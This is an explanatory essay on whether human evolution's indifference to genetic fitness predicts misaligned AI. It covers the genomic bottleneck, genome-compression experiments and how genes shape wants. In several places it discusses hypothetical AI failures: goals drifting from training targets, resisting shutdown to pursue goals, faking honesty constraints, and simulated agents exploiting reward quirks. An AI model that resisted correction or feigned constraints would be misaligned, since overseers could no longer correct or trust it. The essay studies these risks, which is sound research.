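# The genomic bottleneck and the analogy between human evolution and AI training

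## The argument from evolution and the objection about the genome

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. Some researchers expect it to fail for the most capable systems, and they often cite human evolution as a reason. Natural selection favored ancestors who spread copies of their genes, yet humans use contraception, and some choose to have no children. By the same reasoning, a developer who trains an AI toward a goal should not count on getting an AI that wants that goal. A long-running objection to this evolution analogy is that selection could act only through the genome, the set of inherited instructions, which has no obvious counterpart in the training of a modern AI.

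### Selection and training

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more common when their carriers leave more descendants. Mutation and the reshuffling of genes keep producing new variation in these traits. An organism's genome is its full set of inherited DNA, which cells use as they build the body, including the brain. Selection favors inclusive genetic fitness, or fitness for short, which is how well an organism's traits spread copies of its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. For example, a childless woman who keeps three nieces alive through a famine may have fairly high fitness.

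An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a written question, into an output, such as the next word of an answer. Its weights are the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that determine what it does. They start out random, so at first the output is useless.

Gradient descent is the method that makes the output useful. Developers run the network on a batch of examples, measure its error as a single number called the loss, and compute for each weight how much the loss would change if that weight were slightly larger. Every weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

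new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit change in that weight)

Training repeats this procedure a vast number of times with new examples. Some examples come with a right answer, such as the next word in a text. In other parts of training, the network only gets a reward, which is a number that scores what it did, and the update makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Similarly, innate circuits in animal brains turn sweetness or pain into signals that strengthen or weaken the behavior that led to them. Reward signals shape both the network and the animal, but it doesn't follow that either one wants the signals themselves.

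Evolution and AI training can both have two layers, an outer process that shapes and an inner agent that acts. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave these layers the names that many later writers use. The outer process is the base optimizer, and it selects according to the base objective. Sometimes it produces something that itself searches through possible plans for ones that score well by its own standard. They call this a mesa-optimizer, taking *mesa* from the Greek for "below", and its standard is the mesa-objective. Plants don't qualify, and neither does a bottle cap, which pursues nothing and holds water in because a person designed it to. Humans do qualify, and the objective in a human brain differs from fitness. The two objectives need not match, because the base optimizer responds only to how well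 the mesa-optimizer performs.

### The premises

The puzzle about fitness is older than its use against modern AI training. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked why selection had not produced agents who care purely about fitness, who would eat only because they had reasoned that reproduction requires food. The sixteenth item of MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, turns the puzzle into a warning about training. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, then built a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* around it. Neither text sets the argument out step by step, but it comes to something like this:

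1. Natural selection optimized the ancestors of humans for fitness and for nothing else.
2. It produced intelligent agents who do not pursue fitness. They pursue proxies, things such as sweet food and sex that usually went with fitness where those ancestors lived.
3. Once humans had enough technology, they found ways to get the proxies without the fitness.
4. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respects that matter: an outer process blindly adjusts the insides of a system and keeps whatever performs better.
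5. So training a highly capable AI toward a goal will probably produce an AI with other goals, and the gap will show once the AI has options that it lacked in training.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the second premise with the example of a squirrel. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, points out that a squirrel could in principle store nuts as a calculated step toward having descendants. But it would need a brain that understood winter, eating, mating and how they are connected, and its ancestors had to survive the winter long before such a brain existed. Selection could produce an urge to hoard far more easily. Sugar illustrates the third premise. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), selection favored people who enjoyed sweetness because it was associated with energy, and their descendants then invented sucralose,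 which is sweet but contains no energy.

A critical *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the passage that extends the argument to AI. In the passage's example, developers train a model to be a helpful assistant, and training happens to produce internal machinery that steers the model toward cheerful replies from users. A smarter successor with the same machinery would not care about cheerfulness itself and would look for things that suited the machinery better, as sucralose suits the tongue.

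Proponents disagree about how strong a conclusion the argument supports. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call evolution "an evocative analogy" and to some extent an existence proof, but say that they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Yudkowsky claims much more. In item 16 he calls evolution the only case we know about, says that there are deep theoretical reasons to expect the same result again, and considers this point enough by itself to defeat whole categories of alignment proposals. The later book says that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Few people dispute the modest version, that an outer process *can* produce an agent with other goals. The dispute is over the word "probably" in the fifth premise, which depends mostly on the fourth.

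The second premise has critics as well. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (peralice, 2026) argues that selection spreads traits rather than particular molecules, that most people want a future with many people like themselves in it, and that humans are therefore somewhat aligned with fitness. A reader replied that people have babies at a rate far above chance and far below the optimum, so humans could be called either aligned or misaligned. That seems right, but the analogy still holds, because an AI that served its intended purpose only about as faithfully as modern humans serve fitness would not be reassuring.

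### The objection

The simplest form of the objection is that evolution can change only the genome, whereas training changes the learner itself. The genome specifies a brain that learns and the reward circuitry that guides its learning. Each person's experience shapes the rest, and none of what they learn passes into the next generation's DNA. Gradient descent adjusts every weight of the network that will act. Evolution's failure therefore shows how hard it is to determine what an agent wants by choosing only what it starts with, but AI developers can also control its training. They would be in evolution's position only if they could choose a network's design and learning rules but had no control over the training itself.

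Hubinger and colleagues noticed the difference from the start. While discussing why it might be difficult to specify the right objective inside an agent, they remarked that evolution differs from machine learning because its specification of the brain "has to go through the information funnel of DNA". Early humans also could not learn from their senses that DNA existed, so a desire to spread it would have required an inborn theory of it. The remark takes up a few lines in a long paper, and they did not use it as an objection to the analogy.

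Steven Byrnes (2021) proposed matching the genome with the code that engineers write in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's). This changes what every other part of the comparison corresponds to.

| In AI development | Counterpart in the evolution analogy | Counterpart if genome = code |
|---|---|---|
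| Engineers writing the training code | None | Evolution |
| The training code | None | The genome |
| Running the training | Natural selection | Within-lifetime learning |
| The trained network | The human brain | How an adult thinks and acts |

Later critics rely on this table, but Byrnes was answering a different question. He wanted to predict how people will build AGI, and he doubted that a blind search would discover a human-like learning algorithm from scratch. He had no view on whether his own account made safety easier, and he expected "very difficult inner alignment problems" (mismatches between the base objective and the mesa-objective) either way.

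The objection about values developed over the next few years. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Alex Turner argued that a genome cannot wire a reward to a concept the brain has not yet learned. Quintin Pope objected in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that nobody trains AIs by running an outer search over learning processes that each start from nothing, and he considers learning within one human life the better comparison. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu gave the point its clearest technical form in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They distinguish training a network from training a meta-algorithm that will itself train a network. In the second case, they argue, it is unsurprising if the final network has quirks not predicted by the outermost objective, but this is little evidence about the first case, where developers know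 both the objective and the data.

Peralice's January 2026 essay argues that evolution produces a type of organism, whereas a training run produces the actual AI. The essay concludes that if no genome of reasonable size could guarantee an adult who wants something as abstract as fitness, whatever the adult's upbringing, then selection could not have succeeded, and its failure is very weak evidence about what people can achieve by training the "brain" directly.

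In item 15 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky predicts that readers will object that "gradient descent has less of an information bottleneck". He answers that they are favoring the cases in which no outer process produced a general intelligence over the single case in which one did. He is right that there is only one such case, but it is evidence about AI training only to the extent that the same cause is at work there, and the critics have named a cause that AI training lacks. To keep the analogy at full strength, he needs a cause that both processes share, and he would have to find it in the "deep theoretical reasons" of item 16. The critics' argument removes one reason to expect failure, but it does not give a reason to expect success. Barnett and colleagues' further claim, that fine-grained control forces a "much closer and more predictable relationship" between training data and behavior, needs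 evidence from AI.

### Goals and constraints

The analogy has a second mismatch, unrelated to the size of the genome. Fitness is an outcome that an agent could try to maximize, but much of what developers want from an AI is a limit on its conduct, such as not deceiving the people it works for and not resisting being switched off. Such limits work differently from goals, because a person whose goal is a more honest world might lie to further it, while a constraint against lying rules out the lie whatever it would achieve.

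Failure to instill a goal need not predict failure to instill a constraint, partly because the two require different things of the learner. An ancestor pursuing fitness would have had to predict how each act would affect its whole family's descendants decades later, whereas an agent can respect a constraint against deceit by recognizing when it is about to deceive and refraining. Refraining is nearly always possible, while fitness can always be increased further. Feedback on deceit can also be immediate and specific to the act. And a network trained on human writing has probably already learned the concept of deceit. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the book, notes that a current language model will readily give an excellent definition of fitness, but adds that having a concept does not guarantee acting on it.

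The human record is also less discouraging about constraints than about fitness. Selection never rewarded any constraint for its own sake, so evolution contains no direct test. But where people set out to instill restraint, the results look fairly good. Barnett and colleagues point out that a child raised in a culture where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very likely consider it immoral too. The child learns this within a lifetime, without help from selection. Dog breeding, by contrast, worked through the genome. Breeders chose animals partly for how they behaved toward people, and according to the selective-breeding essay, many modern breeds hardly ever attack a human unprompted. The essay concedes that this restraint might not survive in a dog of superhuman intelligence.

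Breeders have done worse when they selected for an outcome without regard to behavior. In Zack Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy* (2024), the pessimist describes breeders who selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop. This produced more aggressive hens, which made their neighbors lay less. The pessimist presents this as evidence against training in general, but it is at least as good evidence for selecting on the behavior one cares about.

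Yudkowsky thinks that constraints have problems too, and the constraint that concerns him most is corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, since "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead", and he reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would permit shutdown. He compares training corrigibility into a capable reasoner to teaching a system that has mastered arithmetic that 222 + 222 = 555 as a special case, which may hold on the training problems and then break on new ones. He still considers this approach somewhat less hopeless than giving an AI the whole of human values and letting it act unchecked. His argument about corrigibility is based on what capable planning involves and doesn't depend on human evolution.

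In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also from the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that selection had to force its information through a narrow channel and that gradient descent does not, but they think the narrowness is part of why some people are honest. Our ancestors had to look honest before they were clever enough to judge when a lie was safe. A handful of genes could not encode a complete guide to lying, so genes that made people actually care about honesty were the simpler solution. Gradient descent can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it has less need of that solution. If they are right, the wide channel that makes a goal easier to instill could also make a constraint easier to fake. The argument is a conjecture, since they describe the biology of friendship and honesty as still at the stage of guesses and offer no experiment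 on networks to support the claim about gradient descent. It does show that the claim that gradient descent gives finer control is separate from the claim that it leads to a better outcome.

How much evolution's failure should worry AI developers therefore depends on three questions. The first is what a genome can determine about a brain, and through the brain about what its owner wants. The second is what training determines about a network and what it leaves open. The third is how much we can infer, given those answers, from one species' indifference to fitness about whether a trained system will keep to the limits its developers tried to teach it.

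## How much of a brain a genome can specify

A genome can pass on only as much information as its DNA can hold. DNA is a sequence of units called bases, which come in four kinds, so each base carries at most 2 bits. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, so it can hold at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, rounds this up to a gigabyte and compares it to about an hour of streaming video.

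Much of that capacity probably does nothing for the body. Selection removes changes that harm their carriers, so the bases that matter stay much the same across species for tens of millions of years. *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) reviews a comparison of 240 mammal species that found this kind of conservation in at least 11.6% of the human genome, or 332 million bases. An earlier paper, *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014), gives a lower estimate. At 2 bits each, 332 million bases come to about 83 megabytes, which have to serve the liver and the immune system as well as the brain.

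Listing a brain's connections would take far more. Zador counts about 10¹¹ neurons (nerve cells) in a human brain, each with more than 1,000 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. That makes about 10¹⁴ synapses. Recording where a synapse leads means picking out one neuron from 10¹¹ candidates, which takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. The full list would then need

10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits per synapse = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

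The whole genome is too small to list the brain's connections by a factor of about 600,000, and its conserved part by a factor of more than 5 million. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) reach a similar result for the cortex alone, the brain's folded outer layer. They estimate that listing the connections of its roughly 10¹⁰ neurons would take 10¹⁵ bits or more. Zador, who also worked on the 2024 paper, named this mismatch the genomic bottleneck and was the first to state it fully, though neuroscientists had known of the problem for decades.

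These numbers are rough, but the conclusion would hold if they were far off. Neurons connect mostly to nearby neurons, for instance, and a nearby target takes fewer bits to specify. With only 10 bits per synapse, the total would still be 10¹⁵ bits. Even a genome as large as the marbled lungfish's, which has over 40 times as much DNA as a human's, could hold less than a ten-thousandth of the list.

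The genome of a small enough animal has room to list every connection between its neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. A table with one bit for every ordered pair of them, marking whether the first connects to the second, takes 302 × 302, or about 91,000 bits. The worm's genome has about 100 million bases, enough to hold the table about 2,000 times. Zador notes that worms of an inbred strain all have largely the same wiring, which fits the idea that their genes specify each connection. A human has about 30 times as much DNA as the worm but 300 million times as many neurons.

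The figure of 10¹⁵ bits is for listing connections that follow no pattern. Patterned wiring has a shorter description, just as the phrase "a million zeros" is shorter than the digits it describes. So each connection in a human brain either follows from a compact rule in the genome or comes from something else, such as experience or chance.

### How short rules build large circuits

Under the simplest wiring rule, each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbors. This produces a grid of any size, though Zador admits that such a nervous system would probably not be very interesting. Molecular tags allow more complex wiring. Neurons display particular molecules on their surfaces, and a growing nerve fiber can use these to find the cells it should connect to. Twenty tags, each present or absent, give about a million distinct labels, and 37 would be enough to give every neuron in a human brain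 its own label.

A genome can also reuse a design. Neuroscientists have long suspected that the cortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit, and in many brain regions the copies are columns arranged side by side. The genome would need to specify the column only once. Other structures finish developing through use. Some cells in the visual cortex respond only to edges at a certain angle, and in models, simple learning rules acting on the cells' own activity sort them into orderly groups.

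Selection should favor animals that are born with much of their adult ability. Zador imagines one species that performs at 98% of its adult level at birth and another that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If nothing else differs, the first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive. The advantage shrinks when the world changes faster than genes can evolve. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but each animal has to learn where the fruit is.

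Complex behavior can develop without much instruction. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024), in *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*, blocked nearly all nerve impulses in zebrafish while the brain was forming by keeping the fish in an anesthetic from 36 hours after fertilization until the sixth day. Once out of the drug, the fish could swim, and when shown moving stripes they turned the correct way 75–90% of the time, compared with about 97% for normally raised fish.

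The treated fish also swam less than half as often as normal ones, apparently in part because the treatment had deformed their bodies. Fish larvae also differ greatly from mammals. In cats and primates, normal development of the visual cortex depends on competition between signals from the two eyes, and depriving young animals of sight causes serious abnormalities.

*Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (2024) sorts 131,811 of the fruit fly's neurons into 8,453 types. If a genome specified connections between types instead of between individual neurons, a yes-or-no table of those connections would be about 240 times smaller. The paper also compares three brain hemispheres from two flies to test how regular the wiring is. When two cell types shared more than ten synapses in one hemisphere, the same link appeared in the others more than 90% of the time. A single-synapse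 link in one fly appeared in a given hemisphere of the other only 42% of the time. More than half of all links, most of them weak, did not recur reliably, although some of this variation is measurement error.

They suggest that the genomic bottleneck could work this way, with the genome approximately specifying cell types and strong links and ignoring most of the weak ones. This is speculation about genes based on a study of wiring, but it suggests that a good part of a brain's 10¹⁵ bits comes from chance events during growth, which no genome would need to store.

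*The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) gives a more general account of how DNA could hold such rules. It compares the genome to the narrow middle layer of an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its inputs, such as images of horses, and learns to rebuild them. The middle layer is too small to store every image, so it ends up holding general features of horses, which the second half of the network can use to generate images of new horses. In the analogy, evolution does the compressing and the growing embryo does the rebuilding. Mitchell and Cheney reject the common comparison of the genome to a blueprint because each part of a blueprint corresponds to a part of the building, whereas most stretches of DNA correspond to no particular part of the body.

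An embryo has to build its own decoder as each round of cell division changes which genes are active. The genome doesn't have to encode the physics of folding proteins or of cells sticking together, and only has to steer those processes. Because they are noisy, animals with identical genomes still turn out different. In Mitchell and Cheney's account, most traits depend on many variants and most variants affect several traits, yet they point out that breeders routinely change one trait without disturbing the others. Their account is an analogy with no experiment of its own, and they leave open how evolution assigns credit for a success to particular parts of a genome.

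### Compressing a network into a genome

Grids and columns don't explain how a genome could encode a skill as specific as building a web. Shuvaev and colleagues raised this problem, then used artificial neural networks to test whether a short description can encode a specific skill.

The method uses two networks. The larger one, the p-network (p for phenotype, an organism's actual features), performs the task. The smaller one, the g-network, represents the genome and only produces the p-network's weights. In the first experiments, each neuron in the p-network has a label of ten binary digits, which represent molecular tags. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons as input and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of neurons produces all the p-network's weights, roughly as development wires a brain.

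The researchers wanted a g-network that was small but still produced a p-network that worked from the start. They wrote this as a quantity to minimize:

J(G) = E₀(G) + λH(G)

G is the g-network. E₀ is the p-network's error with the weights from G, before any training of its own. H is the amount of information in G, which they approximated by counting its parameters. The constant λ sets how much extra error is worth accepting for a smaller genome. In practice, they fixed the g-network's size and minimized the error.

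Training alternated between the two networks. The researchers started with random weights in the p-network and trained it briefly on the task. They then trained the g-network to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as possible, and used its imperfect copy as the starting weights for the next p-network. They repeated this 500 times.

The first task was to recognize handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard image dataset. The p-network had 636,010 parameters and reached about 98% accuracy with ordinary training. A g-network with 1,973 parameters, 322 times fewer, produced a p-network that scored 94% before it had trained on any images. At 470-fold compression the score was 91%. A g-network with only 613 parameters, a 1,038-fold compression, still reached 79%, compared with 10% for guessing.

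The p-network's initial skill depended on how the weights produced by the g-network were arranged, not just on general properties such as their average and spread. When the researchers shuffled those weights, the p-network began at 10% accuracy, no better than chance. It still learned much faster than a network with ordinary random weights, so having weights of about the right sizes helps with learning.

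They also hoped that compression would keep what is generally useful and discard the rest, giving a network a head start on related tasks. But when they used the digit network's g-network to start a p-network on pictures of clothing in the same format, the p-network learned slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. They attributed this to the digit task, which they considered too simple to teach a network anything general about images.

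Results were better on a harder task, CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs of airplanes, cats and eight other categories. The p-network for it had nine layers and about 1.4 million weights. With 92-fold compression, it scored 76% before training, compared with 89% when fully trained. Shuvaev and colleagues then transferred the network to photographs of house numbers. Starting from the g-network's weights worked as well as starting from a full copy of the trained weights, while requiring 92 times fewer numbers. When they transferred only the first layer, the compressed version did better, reaching 50% accuracy after about 3.2 passes through the new images instead of 4.8. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch. The early layers had apparently learned features common to most images, while the late ones were specific to the CIFAR-10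 categories.

The most interesting result comes from HalfCheetah, a simulated runner rewarded for moving forward quickly. Uncompressed networks often learned to make the runner tumble on its head or slide on its back, which earned about as much reward as running. Networks that started from a g-network ran normally. When the researchers raised gravity by 50%, the compressed networks adapted faster, because the others first had to unlearn these habits. Shuvaev and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck acts as a regularizer, meaning a pressure toward simple solutions that keeps a network from exploiting quirks of its training, so the bottleneck may have advantages as well as drawbacks. I would not rely heavily on this result, since the network was tiny (6,092 parameters), the compression was only 4.9-fold and the learning curves come from four training runs.

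Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not model real evolution. They trained both networks by gradient descent for efficiency, whereas evolution has no gradient to follow. Each round also copied what the p-network had learned back into the genome. Real genomes don't allow this kind of inheritance of acquired traits, called Lamarckian, although the researchers argue that the net effect is similar to Darwinian evolution. The compression also falls well short of the factor of several hundred thousand that a human brain would need. They expect larger networks to compress further, because the smallest workable g-network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. The p-network's neurons also come already labeled, whereas a real genome has to direct an embryo to make its neurons and label them.

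Lachi, Huang and colleagues later changed part of this design in *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*. Their genome stored the average and spread of connection strengths for each pair of cell types, and each individual drew its own weights at random from those distributions. This did worse than the original method on digits and photographs at low compression, but better at high compression. Individuals from the same genome also differed a good deal in how well they controlled a simulated four-legged body, especially after the researchers lengthened its legs. Such variation makes it more likely that at least one individual in a population will cope when conditions change.

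*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi et al., 2026) tested memory in networks that read a stream of ones and zeros and had to report, among other things, whether the last several digits contained an odd or even number of ones. A small generator network wired together a chain of identical modules, with one more module for each step up in difficulty. As the task got harder, the number of trained parameters stayed almost constant, whereas it kept growing when the team trained the wiring directly. With small modules, the generated wiring was also more robust to random disturbance. However, success depended more on the random starting weights, and some generators took a long time to start improving. Both teams again used gradient descent, so their results help show what a compact genome could hold, but not much about how easily selection would find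 it.

### What the arithmetic leaves open

The human genome is too small to list the brain's synapses, but that doesn't mean it is too small to specify what a person should want. A sentence of a hundred characters takes up 800 bits in a plain text file. The genome has room for more than 7 million such sentences, and its conserved part for about 800,000. "Have as many surviving descendants as possible" would fit easily, so lack of space doesn't explain why evolution didn't make people want this.

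Zador illustrates how much a short rule can achieve with the instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. This instruction specifies the aim and leaves the wiring to a search. But it works only inside a program that can simulate the board, detect who has won and adjust the network accordingly. Later in the same paper, Zador writes that genomes do not directly encode behaviors or optimization principles, only wiring rules from which these have to arise. An instruction such as "value X" would therefore have to take the form of wiring too.

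A genome can easily specify an attraction or aversion to some things. Sharks are born with an attraction to blood, and rats with an aversion to fox urine. An animal's nose can detect both, so a rule that connects the right smell receptors to the circuits for approach or avoidance would take up very little of a genome. Descendants have no characteristic smell, so to attach a reward to them, a genome would have to pick out a concept that the brain has yet to learn. This is the problem of information inaccessibility that Turner described. Extra capacity for short instructions would not solve it.

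Peralice's claim that no genome of reasonable size could guarantee a desire for fitness therefore needs more support than a count of bits. Size still matters indirectly, because a genome that could list every synapse of an adult brain could install both the concept of a descendant and the desire for one. Since no genome can do that, an innate concept has to come from rules compact enough to fit in the genome, and it is not obvious how complicated such a concept can be. Faces are one of the more demanding cases. Zador reports that monkeys raised without seeing a face prefer faces the first time they see them, though they have to learn which face belongs to whom.

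## How genes shape what an animal comes to want

Genes affect what an animal wants only through several intermediate steps. The genome's wiring rules build circuits, some of which produce rewards and punishments in response to signals from the senses and body. The animal learns from these rewards and punishments, and from everything else it experiences, and so develops its particular adult wants. Selection can change those wants only by changing an earlier step. This is indirect value specification, which shapes what an agent wants through its reward signals and learning rules without specifying the wants directly.

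### From genes to rewards, and from rewards to wants

Hunger is a simple case. One group of neurons in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, becomes active when the body is short of food. Steven Byrnes writes in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised in 2025) that these neurons seem to produce the feeling of hunger and to start rewarding the cortex for getting food. They also reduce fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. Their inputs arrive by much the same routes in every member of the species, so wiring rules can connect those inputs to the neurons.

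Some innate circuits also process visual signals. The superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives input from the eyes, quickly detects motion, faces and threats. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone points out that it can do this before the animal has learned what a face is. Its output can trigger a reflex directly or contribute to a reward.

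Rewards then drive learning in the cortex and in the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex that helps select actions. Many neurons that release the chemical dopamine appear to signal how far a reward differs from what the animal expected. The standard model calculates this as

prediction error = reward now + value expected from here on − value expected a moment ago

Suppose a bell rings shortly before a thirsty monkey gets juice. At first the juice is a surprise, so the prediction error is positive, and it raises the value of whatever came just before. After many repetitions, the bell itself produces the positive error and the juice produces almost none. The monkey now cares about a sound that its genes don't specify. Much of what adult humans want could develop in a similar way from a fairly short list of innate rewards.

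Different rewards can also lead similar learners to different wants. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes asks how, if human and squirrel cortexes use roughly the same learning algorithm, each learns things useful to its own species. His simplified answer is that the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the human's rewards gaining status.

What an animal wants depends on more than its past rewards. Rats find very salty liquid unpleasant when they have enough sodium, but they seek it out when they are short of it. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes experiments in which rats learned to associate a sour or bitter taste with salt. When they later ran short of sodium, they sought out and drank the sour or bitter liquid even though it contained no salt, and even if they had never tasted salt while short of sodium.

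Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge found the same thing with a lever in 2013. Their rats had learned that the lever signaled a squirt of intensely salty water into the mouth, and they turned away from the lever. After drugs depleted their sodium for the first time, the rats approached the lever and nibbled it before they had tasted the salt again. Past rewards can't explain this, because the rats' experiences with the lever had all been unpleasant. Their brains must have stored what the lever signaled and evaluated it against the body's current need.

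The result is solid. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* cites it as a good fit for the theory that bodily state changes how strongly a learned cue attracts an animal, an idea that *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces to the psychologist Frederick Toates in the 1980s. The mechanism is less clear. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that dopamine neurons responded to salt differently depending on the rat's sodium balance. But blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum closely associated with motivation, did not change the rats' appetite for salt.

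### Why a genome cannot point at a concept

The tongue has receptors for salt, but no organ detects death, betrayal or family. Alex Turner's 2022 essay on information inaccessibility illustrates the problem with developers who want an AI that values trees. They can expect the network to learn a concept of a tree, but before training they don't know which parts of the network will encode it or in what form, so they cannot write code in advance to look inside the trained network and count the trees it represents.

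Turner thinks a genome faces the same obstacle. Human concepts probably form in the cortex, which in Turner's view starts out largely random. Even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person. A gene could not build a circuit that fires only when a person thinks about death, because the circuit would have to connect to neurons whose roles experience has not yet settled. Turner draws the same conclusion about thoughts of one's family, cheating on a partner and other people's status.

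The argument is about location rather than complexity. A retina is complicated too, but it forms in the same place by nearly the same steps in almost everyone. Sensory signals, like the smells in Zador's examples, enter the brain at predictable points, so Turner accepts that genes can attach rewards to them.

Turner then argues that at least one of three statements must be true:

1. There is a way to find learned concepts inside a mind, evolution found it, and AI developers could use something like it.
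2. Evolution found a way that AI developers cannot copy.
3. The genome cannot directly address most of the interesting events and concepts in human thought.

Turner favors the last statement and considers it very good news for alignment. If it is true, most people come to care about other people even though no gene located the concept of a person in their brains. AI developers might then be able to do something similar without finding concepts inside a network.

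Genes could connect a circuit to a learned concept if concepts formed in predictable places relative to one another. For example, everyone's visual cortex might first learn edges, then shapes a little further along, then people at a similar distance beyond that. Turner argues against this using people blind from birth, whose cortex develops a dramatically different layout. A circuit connected to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in a blind person, who would then lack whatever concern for others the circuit normally supplies. Because blind people do care about others, Turner concludes that such a circuit either doesn't exist or isn't what makes people care.

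One reader objected that brains can differ in physical layout without differing in how their concepts relate to one another. That seems right. The evidence from blindness is strong against the idea that a concept has a fixed position in the brain, but much weaker against the idea that a circuit finds a concept by its pattern of activity.

Another reader suggested a way to do that. The genome could encode a few compressed images of trees, and a circuit in the finished brain could pick out the neurons that responded most strongly to them. The genome might specify the concept of death similarly, as whatever follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves others unable to act. Turner replied that such ideas resemble alignment proposals that are hard to refute on paper but fail when tried, and that the supporting concepts are mostly inaccessible to the genome too. Quintin Pope added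 that children often have to be told that death is bad and isn't a long sleep, which would be odd if they had an innate aversion to death that took effect once they formed the concept.

Turner's confidence has since changed. The original essay gave less than a 4% chance to the idea that evolution had built a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people. Turner later put the chance that the genome reaches several interesting mental events at 8%, then 3%, and in October 2024 raised it to 30% because of gradient routing, a training method that confines what a network learns from chosen data to chosen parts of the network. If brains do something comparable, the genome could influence roughly where a concept forms. Nobody has shown that they do, but the possibility means that Turner's argument makes its conclusion about human brains probable, not proven.

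### Sutskever's puzzle

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, described the same problem to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. Sutskever finds the desire for food that smells good easy to explain, since the genome can connect a smell sensor to dopamine neurons. But people also care a great deal about their social standing, and no sensor detects that, so the brain has to combine many pieces of information to work out what is going on socially. Sutskever believes that these social desires are innate and that many evolved recently, but said he knew of no good hypothesis for how the genome encodes them.

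Sutskever offered one guess and then rejected it. Neurons connect mostly to their neighbors, so neurons that work on the same task cluster into regions, and most regions sit in about the same place in everyone. Evolution might therefore have stored a region's location, like GPS coordinates, with an instruction to care about whatever makes the neurons there fire. Patel raised blindness as a counterexample, as Turner had. Sutskever agreed and added a stronger one, that some people lose half their brain in childhood and the usual regions all end up in the half that remains.

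Surgeons remove half the brain in some children with severe epilepsy. If a social desire depended on fixed coordinates in the removed half, it should disappear with that half. Mirror-image coordinates on the other side would not solve this problem, because the remaining half has to take on extra functions, and a fixed spot could end up doing a different job. Sutskever was making a general point and did not cite measurements of these patients' social desires. But if brain regions can move as far as he describes, fixed coordinates are a poor explanation.

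The surgery does leave the hypothalamus and brainstem in place, so the objection would not apply to a theory that puts the innate part of a desire there and lets it connect to concepts wherever they form. Three proposals work this way.

### Innate stand-ins

In a reply to Turner, Jacob Cannell proposed proxy matching, in which the genome builds a simple innate circuit whose activity roughly coincides with that of a target concept. The innate circuit guides learning during a critical period, and the learned circuit gradually takes over. The innate circuit can be far simpler than the concept because it only has to distinguish its target from the alternatives available at that stage.

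The standard example is imprinting. Baby geese follow a conspicuous object they see during a window 13 to 16 hours after hatching. This is nearly always their mother, but in her absence they will follow a person, a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests how this could happen, though he says he hasn't read the literature deeply. In his account, a crude detector in the bird's midbrain responds to something mother-like and sends a training signal to a learned recognizer, which adjusts until it responds strongly to whatever the gosling is looking at. The training signal stops permanently when the window closes. The gosling can then recognize its own mother, although no gene contained a description of her.

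Experiments on chicks in the 1980s support the distinction between a crude innate preference and a learned one. Gabriel Horn and Brian McCabe damaged a region of the forebrain in chicks that had been exposed to either a rotating red box or a stuffed hen. The damage greatly weakened the preference for the box but had much less effect on the preference for the hen. Chicks seem to have an innate attraction to hen-like things that doesn't depend on the region where they store what they have learned.

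Cannell extends the idea to sexual attraction, jealousy and empathy, and sees cases where they misfire as evidence for it. Pornography, for example, can arouse people because images of bodies trigger the innate circuits. In his account, jealousy builds on an existing attraction to a particular person and on signs of interest such as eye contact, smiling and tone of voice.

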